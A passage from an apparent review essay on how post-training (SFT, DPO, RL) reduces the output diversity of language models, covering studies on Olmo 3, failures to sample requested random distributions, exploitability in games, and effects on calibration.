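where Δ measures how far training has raised the preferred reply's log-odds against the rejected one, compared with the reference model. If a dataset contains only one rating of each pair, as if the preferred reply would always win, this loss keeps falling as Δ grows. Nothing in it marks the point at which the rejected reply has become rare enough.

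The loss also depends only on the relative likelihood of the two replies, so DPO can reduce it by making the rejected reply less likely, even if the preferred reply doesn't become more likely. A good reply can therefore become very unlikely because a rater liked another one slightly better. DPO may have the opposite effect among the preferred replies. In the equations of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, it pushes the probabilities of these replies towards equality, though the replies may still be similar in substance.

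### Raters' preference for familiar text

Preference data can favour common answers even when a rarer answer is just as good. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that raters tend to prefer replies to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when other replies are equally correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this tendency typicality bias and treats it as a problem with the data, not just with the training algorithm.

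A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose raters add α · log π_ref(y) to the reward that a reply deserves on its merits. Among equally good replies, the best distribution is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β).

This is the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/(1 + α/β), except that it applies to whole replies instead of single tokens. If α and β are both 0.1, a 60/40 split becomes about 69/31. If α stays at 0.1 and β is 0.01, it becomes about 99/1. Without the bias, the split would stay at 60/40 in both cases.

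Collecting more ratings from similar raters wouldn't correct for their preference for familiar text, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of what they prefer.

### How this compares with animals that learn to maximize

Koehler and James pointed out that ordinary reward learning can also lead animals to maximize. If a learner of the kind Sinha and colleagues describe starts the light game by guessing each colour half the time, green earns an average of 0.7 and red 0.3, so the updates are +0.10 for green and −0.10 for red. The learner ends up maximizing, as Saldana and colleagues' baboons did.

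With a KL penalty and a reference model that guesses each colour equally often, the best chance of guessing green is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.4/β)).

This has the same form as the rule that Feher da Silva and colleagues fitted to people's predictions, with 1/β in place of θ. The model would match the 70/30 odds only if β happened to be about 0.47. If β were 0.1, it would guess green 98% of the time.

Maximizing improves accuracy in the light game, but a model gains nothing by dropping one of two equally correct answers. The closest parallel is the baboons that kept choosing one position on the screen once they no longer lost food for making errors, though they may just have been saving effort.

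Many animals get less from a favourite option the more they or their rivals use it, but graders in ordinary RL give a correct answer the same reward however many times the model has already produced it.

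## How much variety do post-trained models lose?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of diversity in Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Its developers released a copy after each stage of training, so the researchers could compare 13 versions with the same starting point. They used prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, programming, stories and questions about contested values, and collected 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The diversity score is the average distance between these lists, and it is 0 when all 16 answers mean the same thing.

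By this measure, two fully post-trained versions kept only about a third of the base model's diversity. One of them, Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the other, Instruct, answers directly. The table shows how much each stage of training added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
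| RL | +4 | −5 |
| Left at the end | 38 | 34 |

SFT caused the largest loss of diversity in both cases. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two teacher models. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model produced by that stage, but used examples from a wider range of sources. It recovered 40% of the lost diversity on the typical task, as one would expect if SFT makes a model match its examples. DPO then removed much of the diversity that remained after SFT, so the broader examples didn't help Instruct in the end. Karouzos and colleagues didn't vary the number of teachers on its own, so other differences between the two sets of examples may have mattered.

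Among the same 16 answers, the effective number of different answers averaged about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the finished models. The number fell from 6.9 to 2.6 for stories, and from 2.1 to 1.3 in Think for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

Someone who compared only the wording of the stories could miss this loss of variety in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's score for variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the finished model, while its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

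Six other versions of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to RL, without SFT or DPO, and kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Most of these versions had also changed little in other ways, so this doesn't show that RL is harmless. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's 97% of the time. RL also reduced diversity more in some cases than the averages suggest. On GSM8K, it lowered Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

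### Does written reasoning cause the narrowing?

Think might give similar answers because its reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. To check, Karouzos and colleagues made Think skip the reasoning and answer immediately. They report that this never restored diversity, and their results support this for most tasks. Across the 12 tasks other than summarization, the average diversity score was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by more than 30 on geometry problems.

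Summaries were an exception. Without reasoning, the diversity of Think's summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and its two sets of news summaries also became more varied. But the summaries got worse. On one set of news articles, a judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% of the time without it. Skipping the reasoning can therefore restore some variety, but in these cases much of it may have come from poor summaries.

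### How much of the loss is wrong answers?

When a model stops making mistakes, its answers usually become less varied, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from other losses of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. If training had only removed mistakes, the correct answers would be as varied as before.

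The table gives their estimates of how much of the lost diversity was also missing among the correct answers.

| Task | Share of the loss due to narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three sets of problems) | 57% to 64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The programming figures are the least reliable. The base model passed the HumanEval tests on only 1.6% of first attempts, which leaves few correct programs to compare. For MBPP, the result depends on which model versions are compared. Between the base model and the finished Think model, diversity fell from 0.291 to 0.089 among all programs and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct ones. By that comparison, the drop among correct programs is about 65% of the drop among all programs, instead of 38%. Correct programs also became more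 alike in structure.

Losing variety among correct answers matters if a user plans to combine several attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Most of that gap is because Think was already right 93% of the time, so a comparison between equally accurate models is fairer. On a set of algebra problems, Think without reasoning and one of the RL-only versions were both right about 49% of the time. Taking the most common answer added 7 points for Think and 15 for the RL-only version, whose correct answers were twice as varied.

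Voting lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

Some of Think's largest losses were on questions where people disagree or are often mistaken. It lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA. Its only larger loss was 80%, on one set of news summaries. But in a separate test for contradictions on PRISM, Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a range of views or just inconsistency.

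### Do larger models keep more variety?

Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, is a small model by current standards. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that larger models had less variety after post-training than smaller ones. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled features such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name.

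Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories. Asking for several different stories in one reply increased variety, but no tuned model matched its base model.

Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models lose more variety because they fit the fine-tuning examples more closely. In the researchers' own training runs, the models that fitted the examples most closely wrote the least varied stories, and adding examples of the same kind reduced variety further.

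### What happens when a user asks for randomness?

It is hard to say how varied a set of stories or summaries should be. Asking a model for a random choice tests variety more directly because the target is exact.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to make random choices, repeating each request in 200 separate calls at temperature 1. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. It answered 7 in 97% of calls when asked for an integer from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% when asked to flip a coin. When told not to pick 42, it still favored one number, answering 37 in 52% of calls.

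Stating the probabilities didn't help. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. When told to choose 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4, it always chose 1.

Raising the temperature can't fix this. With no instruction about probabilities, GPT-4o's odds of answering A over B were about 665 to 1. Telling it to answer B 30% of the time raised them to about 2.5 million to 1. Turning those odds into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2.

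In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to give an answer with a stated probability, which they varied in small steps, and found a sudden switch at 50%. When asked to answer "1" with a probability of 49% and "0" otherwise, the models almost always answered "0". All eight models tested behaved roughly this way. When two words each had a stated probability of 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred some words over others, such as "sun" over "moon", but it stopped giving the preferred word once that word's stated probability was lowered to 49%.

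Newer models differ more than these results suggest. Jang and colleagues also asked five other models for a random integer from 1 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of the total. But even GPT-5.4 was far from uniform on other tests. When told to pick a number from 1 to 5 with equal probabilities, it gave its most common answer 46% of the time.

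### How the error grows during post-training

To find out whether post-training was responsible, Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured error as the total variation (TV) distance between the requested distribution and the distribution of the model's answers, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For example, a model asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time would have an error of 0.3 if it always answered A. They tested five target distributions, including a fair coin and a uniform choice from five numbers. A model that always gave one of the most likely answers would have an average error of 0.54.

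| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Qwen2.5 therefore ended up with no useful randomness on these targets. In OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the error grew with each stage of post-training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Because each stage built on the last, these figures don't show how much damage DPO or RLVR would do alone.

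Additional training doesn't by itself cause the problem. A version of Qwen2.5 further pretrained on a large amount of code had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than the original base model's.

One possible flaw in the comparison between base and tuned models is that they received different prompts. The base models saw three worked examples before each question, since they don't reliably follow bare instructions, and the tuned models saw none. To address this, Jang and colleagues took the change that instruction tuning had made to every weight in Qwen2.5, added different fractions of it to the base model, and gave all the resulting models the same prompt. The average error rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125% of it, which goes beyond the released model. OLMo-2's SFT followed the same pattern, so the difference in prompts can't explain the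 whole effect.

### Knowing the odds without following them

GPT-4o could reproduce the requested distributions, but not when it gave one answer at a time. When Jang and colleagues asked it to write out the probabilities, or to list 20 answers in the right proportions, the average error was only 0.03, compared with 0.52 for single answers. They found a similar gap when they used models to simulate responses to opinion surveys.

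The lists had the right proportions, but their order wasn't random. GPT-4o arranged the 20 items in almost the same order every time, and for a fair coin it tended to alternate heads and tails. When the requested list had only one item, the original problem returned.

Yang and Zhang found that models balance the totals within a reply. When asked for two answers, each with a 49% chance of being "1", they usually gave "0" first and then "1". With ten answers and a 15% chance of "1", most models gave exactly one "1" far more often than chance would produce.

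Foster found the same habit in newer models when he showed them a record of their earlier choices. Gemma 4 made 48 sequences of ten choices between two equally likely letters, and every sequence contained exactly five of each. If the choices were independent, only about 12 of the 48 would split evenly. The totals matched the instructed probabilities exactly, but anyone who had seen the first nine choices in a sequence could predict the tenth.

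Reasoning step by step doesn't supply the missing randomness. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o had to invent a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. It applied the rule correctly in every call, but its numbers were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

In Foster's experiments, reasoning often made models' choices match the stated probabilities less closely. He tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. Qwen3.8's choices were off by an average of 9 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18 when it reasoned first. Gemma 4 always picked the more likely letter when the odds were unequal, with or without reasoning.

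A model that always picked the more likely letter, and split its choices evenly when the odds were equal, would be off by an average of 15.4 points in this test. When they reasoned without outside help, all six models were off by 15.5 to 18.7 points.

Foster almost completely solved this part of the problem by letting the models request random numbers between 0 and 1 from a tool. The models used it for nearly every choice, and their average errors fell to between 1 and 3 points, about as small as the number of trials allowed. They could use a random number to make the right choice but couldn't produce the number themselves.

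### What an opponent can gain

Predictable choices are a disadvantage when an opponent can exploit them. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors and a game of hiding in one of seven places. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities for its next move and always chose the best reply to the model's most likely move. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter versions. Tulu 3 is an open post-training recipe whose developers released the model after each stage.

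| Player | Rock-paper-scissors: wins minus losses, per 100 rounds | Hiding game: rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 86% |
| Base model | −15 | 76% |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | −21 | 53% |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | −34 | 35% |
| Tulu 3 after RL | −34 | 33% |
| Meta's own instruction-tuned version | −50 | 31% |

Few real opponents can read a model's probabilities, so these results are close to a worst case. But an opponent could estimate those probabilities by playing many rounds against another copy of the same model. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which an observant opponent could also use.

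A random-number tool didn't fully solve the problem in Foster's version of matching pennies. The models had to decide that they needed a mix and work out the proportions, rather than just carry out a given mix as in the task with stated probabilities. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of its decisions when Row's prizes made both options equally attractive, but in 7% when the multiplier raised Row's prize for Top. Nemotron used the tool often but still chose the wrong proportions as Column. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied the choices of Gemma 4, Nemotron, Qwen3.8 or Gemini could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Foster found no statistically significant gain against Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, which used the tool in most decisions.

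Some of the models failed to mix even though they could calculate the equilibrium. Foster read a sample of their reasoning and found that in every reply he checked from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model had calculated the equilibrium correctly, then argued for one of the two moves anyway. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be tossing a coin in equilibrium, but that it had to pick something, and it picked Top.

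### Base models are imperfect samplers too

These comparisons can make base models look better than they are. In Jang and colleagues' tests, all three base models had average errors of about 0.2 and did badly on both of the uneven five-way targets. Tuning can also reduce error. On the 70/30 target, the instruction-tuned Llama had an error of 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model.

Some of the tuned models' biases also begin in pretraining. When West and Potts asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, every tuned Llama strongly favoured 7, which people also tend to choose when they try to be random. The base model's answers were much closer to uniform, but 7 was its most common answer too. For the base model and every tuned version, the larger model's answers were further from uniform than the smaller model's.

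The base model did better on sequences. Only about 1 in 650 sequences of ten truly random integers from 0 to 10 has no repeats. The base model repeated numbers about as often as a random process would, while the most common result for every tuned model was a sequence with no repeats.

Base models don't fully match the variety of ordinary text either. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) took openings of three to five tokens from the training text of three model families, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They compared the next few tokens in the original text with the models' continuations. Their variety score can be read as an effective number of different continuations, after allowing for the variety of the openings. Even with plain sampling, which leaves the models' probabilities unchanged, OLMo's continuations scored 12% lower than its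 training text, and Pythia's and GPT-Neo's about 8% lower.

These losses are much smaller than those Karouzos and colleagues found after post-training, although the two studies used different measures and Wu and Farnia's continuations were only two to four tokens long. A base model at temperature 1 is best seen as an approximate probability matcher that tends to err towards too little variety.

### Is this maximizing?

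A model that always gives its most probable answer is maximizing only if that answer is also the best one for the task.

On questions with one correct answer, losing variety often means dropping wrong answers. Think gave fewer different answers to the GSM8K problems than the base model did, but it was right 93% of the time instead of 56%. Dropping wrong answers was a benefit of training. Narrowing among correct answers did not add to that benefit, because a program that checks only whether an answer is right gives them all the same score.

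Creative writing is harder to classify. The judge in Karouzos and colleagues' study almost always preferred the post-trained models' stories, so those models may have given up variety for quality. In a small contest run by West and Potts, human judges compared four-line poems by a base model and two tuned models on four topics. They rated the base model's poem the most original on every topic but never the most pleasant, and they liked it best on only one. Their overall preferences were more closely related to pleasantness than to originality, so training on such preferences would probably favour pleasant poems. A model that writes them is maximizing what judges prefer, which is not what a reader looking for a new idea wants.

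Always answering 42 is better described as arbitrary fixation than as maximizing. Arbitrary fixation means settling on one option when others are just as good or when the task calls for a mixture. Each integer from 1 to 100 is an equally good reply to a single request for a random one, so preferring 42 has no benefit. Over many requests, the user wants the numbers to come up equally often, and a model that gives one of them 78% of the time has a TV distance of at least 0.77 from that target. The favourite may be a number that people often write in similar contexts, as 7 seems to be, but that doesn't make it a better answer.

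Foster's game contains examples of both. Gemma 4's habit of picking the first-listed move when the multiplier was 2 was fixation, since Row had no reason to prefer either move. The models were responding to the prizes when they chose Top almost every time at a multiplier of 8, where Top is the better choice against any opponent who plays Left more than one time in eight. They were maximizing, which works only if the opponent doesn't anticipate it. An opponent who does can always play Right, and with a base prize of $10, Row then earns $10 a round instead of the $18.75 it can expect in equilibrium.

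The 70/30 instruction falls between the two. The models responded to the percentages, since they switched letters when the percentages were swapped, and they chose the likelier letter, as a maximizer would in the light game. But the user had asked for a mixture, and the task had no outcome to predict and no reward for a correct guess.

Yang and Zhang gave an example of how this confusion could distort a scientific result. They told models to assign a fragment of genetic material to gene A or gene B, both of which it matched equally well. Of the earlier fragments that matched only one gene, 1,000 matched A and 1,500 matched B, and the user wanted the final totals to reflect how active each gene was. The five models they tested worked out that they should choose A 40% of the time, and then almost always chose B. For a single fragment, B is the better guess, with a 60% chance of being right.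 But if a model assigned another 1,000 ambiguous fragments to B, gene A's share of the total would fall from 40% to 29%.

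## Does the loss of variety harm calibration?

A forecaster who says "green, 70%" on every trial of the light game is maximizing and also perfectly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the same point about language models. Always giving the favourite answer therefore doesn't harm calibration, as long as the confidence doesn't come from the variety of the answers.

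The loss of variety often harms calibration. A user can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the replies agree. When training concentrates a model's answers, both estimates move towards 100%, whether or not the answers become more accurate. A user can also ask the model to state its confidence in words, but this is a separate output that training may improve, worsen or leave unchanged.

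Suppose a model gives answer A to a question in 70% of samples and answer B in 30%. On questions like this one, A is right 70% of the time and B is right otherwise. Training then makes the model answer A every time.

| | Before collapse | After collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single reply is right | 58% | 70% |
| Chance that A is right | 70% | 70% |
| Share of replies that give A | 70% | 100% |
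| Honest stated confidence in A | 70% | 70% |

The user gets more right answers but loses the warning that disagreement used to give. An honest statement of confidence would still provide it.

### Measuring the error

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, such as 90% to 100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

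ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

A hypothetical model repeatedly answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On the easy questions, its favourite answer makes up 90% of samples and is right 90% of the time. On the hard ones, both figures are 60%. The shares match the accuracies, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. If training raises the shares to 99% and 80% without changing any favourite, the ECE becomes 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.145. If it raises all the shares to 100%, every answer falls into one bin with an accuracy of 75%, and the ECE is 0.25.

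Relabelling every answer as 75% confident would bring that last figure back to 0, but easy and hard questions would still have the same confidence. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, AUROC is 0.70 both before training and after the partial collapse, because the easy questions keep their higher confidence. Rescaling can repair this kind of partial collapse. After the complete collapse, AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, and rescaling cannot recover the lost difference between easy and hard questions.

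### Confidence before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave early evidence that post-training could make a well-calibrated model less calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities were still informative, however. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's medical exam answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Few developers have published such comparisons since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine later model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

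Outside researchers can still test open-weight models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It measured each model's confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
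|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. The chat format, which presents text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added 0.03 to the average calibration error, and the training itself added 0.13. When a model answers with a single letter, the probability it assigns to each letter is also how often it would pick that letter at temperature 1. In this test, overconfidence and lost variety are therefore largely the same change.

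Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests of free-text answers on models with up to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 replies to each question. Base models' short answers were well calibrated regardless of model size. Many instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated, and usually overconfident. The base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B were better calibrated than the version trained with SFT and then DPO. This fits their theory that calibration comes from minimizing cross-entropy, since DPO minimizes a different loss.

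The theory's second condition is that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer. Step-by-step reasoning breaks this condition because the model usually can't predict the result of a hard calculation in advance. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the replies. In such a case, losing some variety could improve calibration. If the most common answer is right 95% of the time but appears in only 60% of replies, training that raises its share to 95% removes the calibration error.

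The evidence on SFT is mixed. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to test Olmo 2 after successive stages of post-training, and found that SFT harmed calibration too. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer, while Nakkiran and colleagues used the share of replies with the same meaning, so the two results may not conflict. SFT could also cause overconfidence if its examples contain confident answers to questions the model can't answer.

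### When the replies all agree

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, shows how complete collapse removes the signal in repeated samples. On 40% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions, ten replies from a post-trained model all had the same meaning, judged by overlap in wording. Because agreement was identical across these questions, it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.5). The model's uncertainty about individual tokens was still slightly informative (AUROC 0.60).

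The problem varies greatly between models. In the same kind of test, all replies agreed on 1% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for its post-trained version, but only 0.5% for a post-trained version of Tulu 3.

Written reasoning can have a similar effect without changing a model's weights. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, and *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the two modes at two model sizes on five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

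Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the replies were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A user who relies on agreement among replies will therefore see fewer wrong answers, but those that remain are harder to notice.

### When RL lowers the error

In some experiments, RL reduces calibration error. *Know When You're Wrong* trained Qwen3-4B further with GRPO, and the model's average ECE over seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.135. DPO lowered it to 0.117.

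Most of the improvement in ECE with GRPO came from higher accuracy. If an overconfident model becomes 2.4 percentage points more accurate, as this one did, and its confidence stays the same, its ECE falls by 0.024. The actual fall was 0.028. The model's confidence was hardly any better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.809 compared with 0.806. The model had also been trained with RL before the experiment, so the result doesn't show what RL does to a well-calibrated model.

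Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) found that overall calibration error can hide growing overconfidence. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on maths problems from 49% to 60% and lowered its expected calibration error from 0.311 to 0.248. But when they counted only the bins in which confidence exceeded accuracy, the error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

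However, reward maximization doesn't have to produce overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of biology experiments, such as whether altering one gene would strongly affect a cell. The model stated a probability and received the logarithmic score as its reward. Its ECE was 0.04 when trained with the RL methods PPO and RLOO but 0.29 with GRPO, although the predictions were about equally accurate.

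Bereket and Leskovec traced the difference to a step in which GRPO divides each reply's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose the true chance of a "yes" is 70%, and a group contains two predictions, 70% and 90%. The 90% prediction scores slightly better after a "yes" and much worse after a "no", so the 70% prediction scores better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every win and loss the same size. The 90% prediction now gains one unit 70% of the time and loses one unit 30% of the time, so training favours it. In effect, the division replaces the logarithmic score with a count of wins. When Bereket and Leskovec removed it, GRPO's predictions became well calibrated too.

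### Confidence in the model's own words

Stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities, though it is often still poorly calibrated. Tan and colleagues tested three post-trained models on five sets of questions. Stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 13 of the 15 comparisons, but its ECE still ranged from 0.15 to 0.48.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found worse calibration with a harder test, in which they presented each of the four options on an MMLU question as the model's own answer and asked for a percentage confidence in it. The tuned models' ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. When the same options appeared as the user's answer, stated confidence was 18 percentage points lower on average and ECE fell by 0.18. Part of the overconfidence therefore depends on who seems to have given the answer, and a developer can reduce it by changing the prompt.

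A model can also state almost the same confidence every time. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B gave the highest level of confidence for 98% of its answers, but only 57% were right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, while a simple classifier that read its internal activations reached 0.81. The activations therefore contained information about likely errors that the stated confidence did not reflect.

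Training a model to state its confidence can also reduce the variety of the confidence values it gives. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), RL updates each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it, so common values crowd out rare ones. Sinha and colleagues described the same process for answers. After such training, average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, although accuracy was 39.1% lower. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that confidence stated before reasoning can also narrow to a few values early in training. A model can be calibrated without giving varied answers to the same question, but its confidence must vary between questions to be useful.

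### Repairing confidence without changing the answers

Several methods correct a model's overconfidence without changing its answers, which suggests that a lack of variety in the answers is not the only cause of overconfidence.

The simplest fix is to rescale the probabilities. If training has turned a 70/30 split into 99/1, applying a temperature of about 5.4 restores the original split without changing which answer is most likely. A developer can use the rescaled probability as the model's confidence and still have the model give its most likely answer every time. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) chooses the temperature by comparing a tuned model with a base model, so the method doesn't need correct answers. The base model can come from another developer. With Google's Gemma-3-12B as the base model, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE)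 fell from 0.21 to 0.07.

Tan and colleagues let the tuned model write the answer, then measured confidence as the average probability that its base model gives to each token of that answer. On TriviaQA, this lowered ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo 2. On two other sets of factual questions, ECE stayed between 0.21 and 0.32, so a base model's probabilities are not a reliable measure of confidence for every answer.

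Another option is to train the model to judge its own answers. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the model answered each open-ended question and then judged whether its answer was correct, with the probability of "Yes" serving as its confidence. After RL, a round of SFT that included these judgements lowered average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, and raised accuracy from 78% to 82%.

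The repair made it easier to control how often a model searched for information. The researchers built a system that looked up documents whenever confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Before the extra SFT, most confidence values were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions with a search from 25% to 31%. Afterwards, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%. By searching on 58% of questions, the repaired system achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from always searching.

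RL can also reward both the answer and the confidence. In the method RLCR, whose formula *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets out, the model states a confidence q with each answer and earns

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². In the example with answers A and B, giving A with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while giving B with 30% confidence earns 0.09. The best policy is to answer A every time and say "70%", just as the forecaster did with green.

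With a logarithmic penalty (using natural logarithms), a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right can do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compared the logarithmic and squared penalties on a toy task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave invalid answers almost every time, and its accuracy and ECE were both 0. With the squared penalty, its accuracy was 34% and its ECE was 0.02.

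Training for both correctness and calibration can reduce accuracy. On maths problems, Ma and colleagues found that RLCR lowered the ECE of stated confidence to 0.139, from 0.372 with GRPO. Average accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, but on one set of competition problems it fell from 40% to 33%. Their method, DCPO, rewards correctness only on the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and calibration only on the tokens that state the confidence. It lowered ECE to 0.128 while keeping accuracy at 61%, about the same as the best result with GRPO.

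## Does the loss of variety harm exploration?

A well-calibrated model's confidence can show a user that its answer may be wrong, but the user still needs a different answer to try next. Losing variety does the most harm when someone samples a model many times and can recognize a correct answer, or when a model is learning from its own attempts. It matters less when a single model makes a series of choices and is given the results of the earlier ones.

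### Repeated attempts at the same problem

Researchers measure success over several attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem independently has a probability p of being right, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

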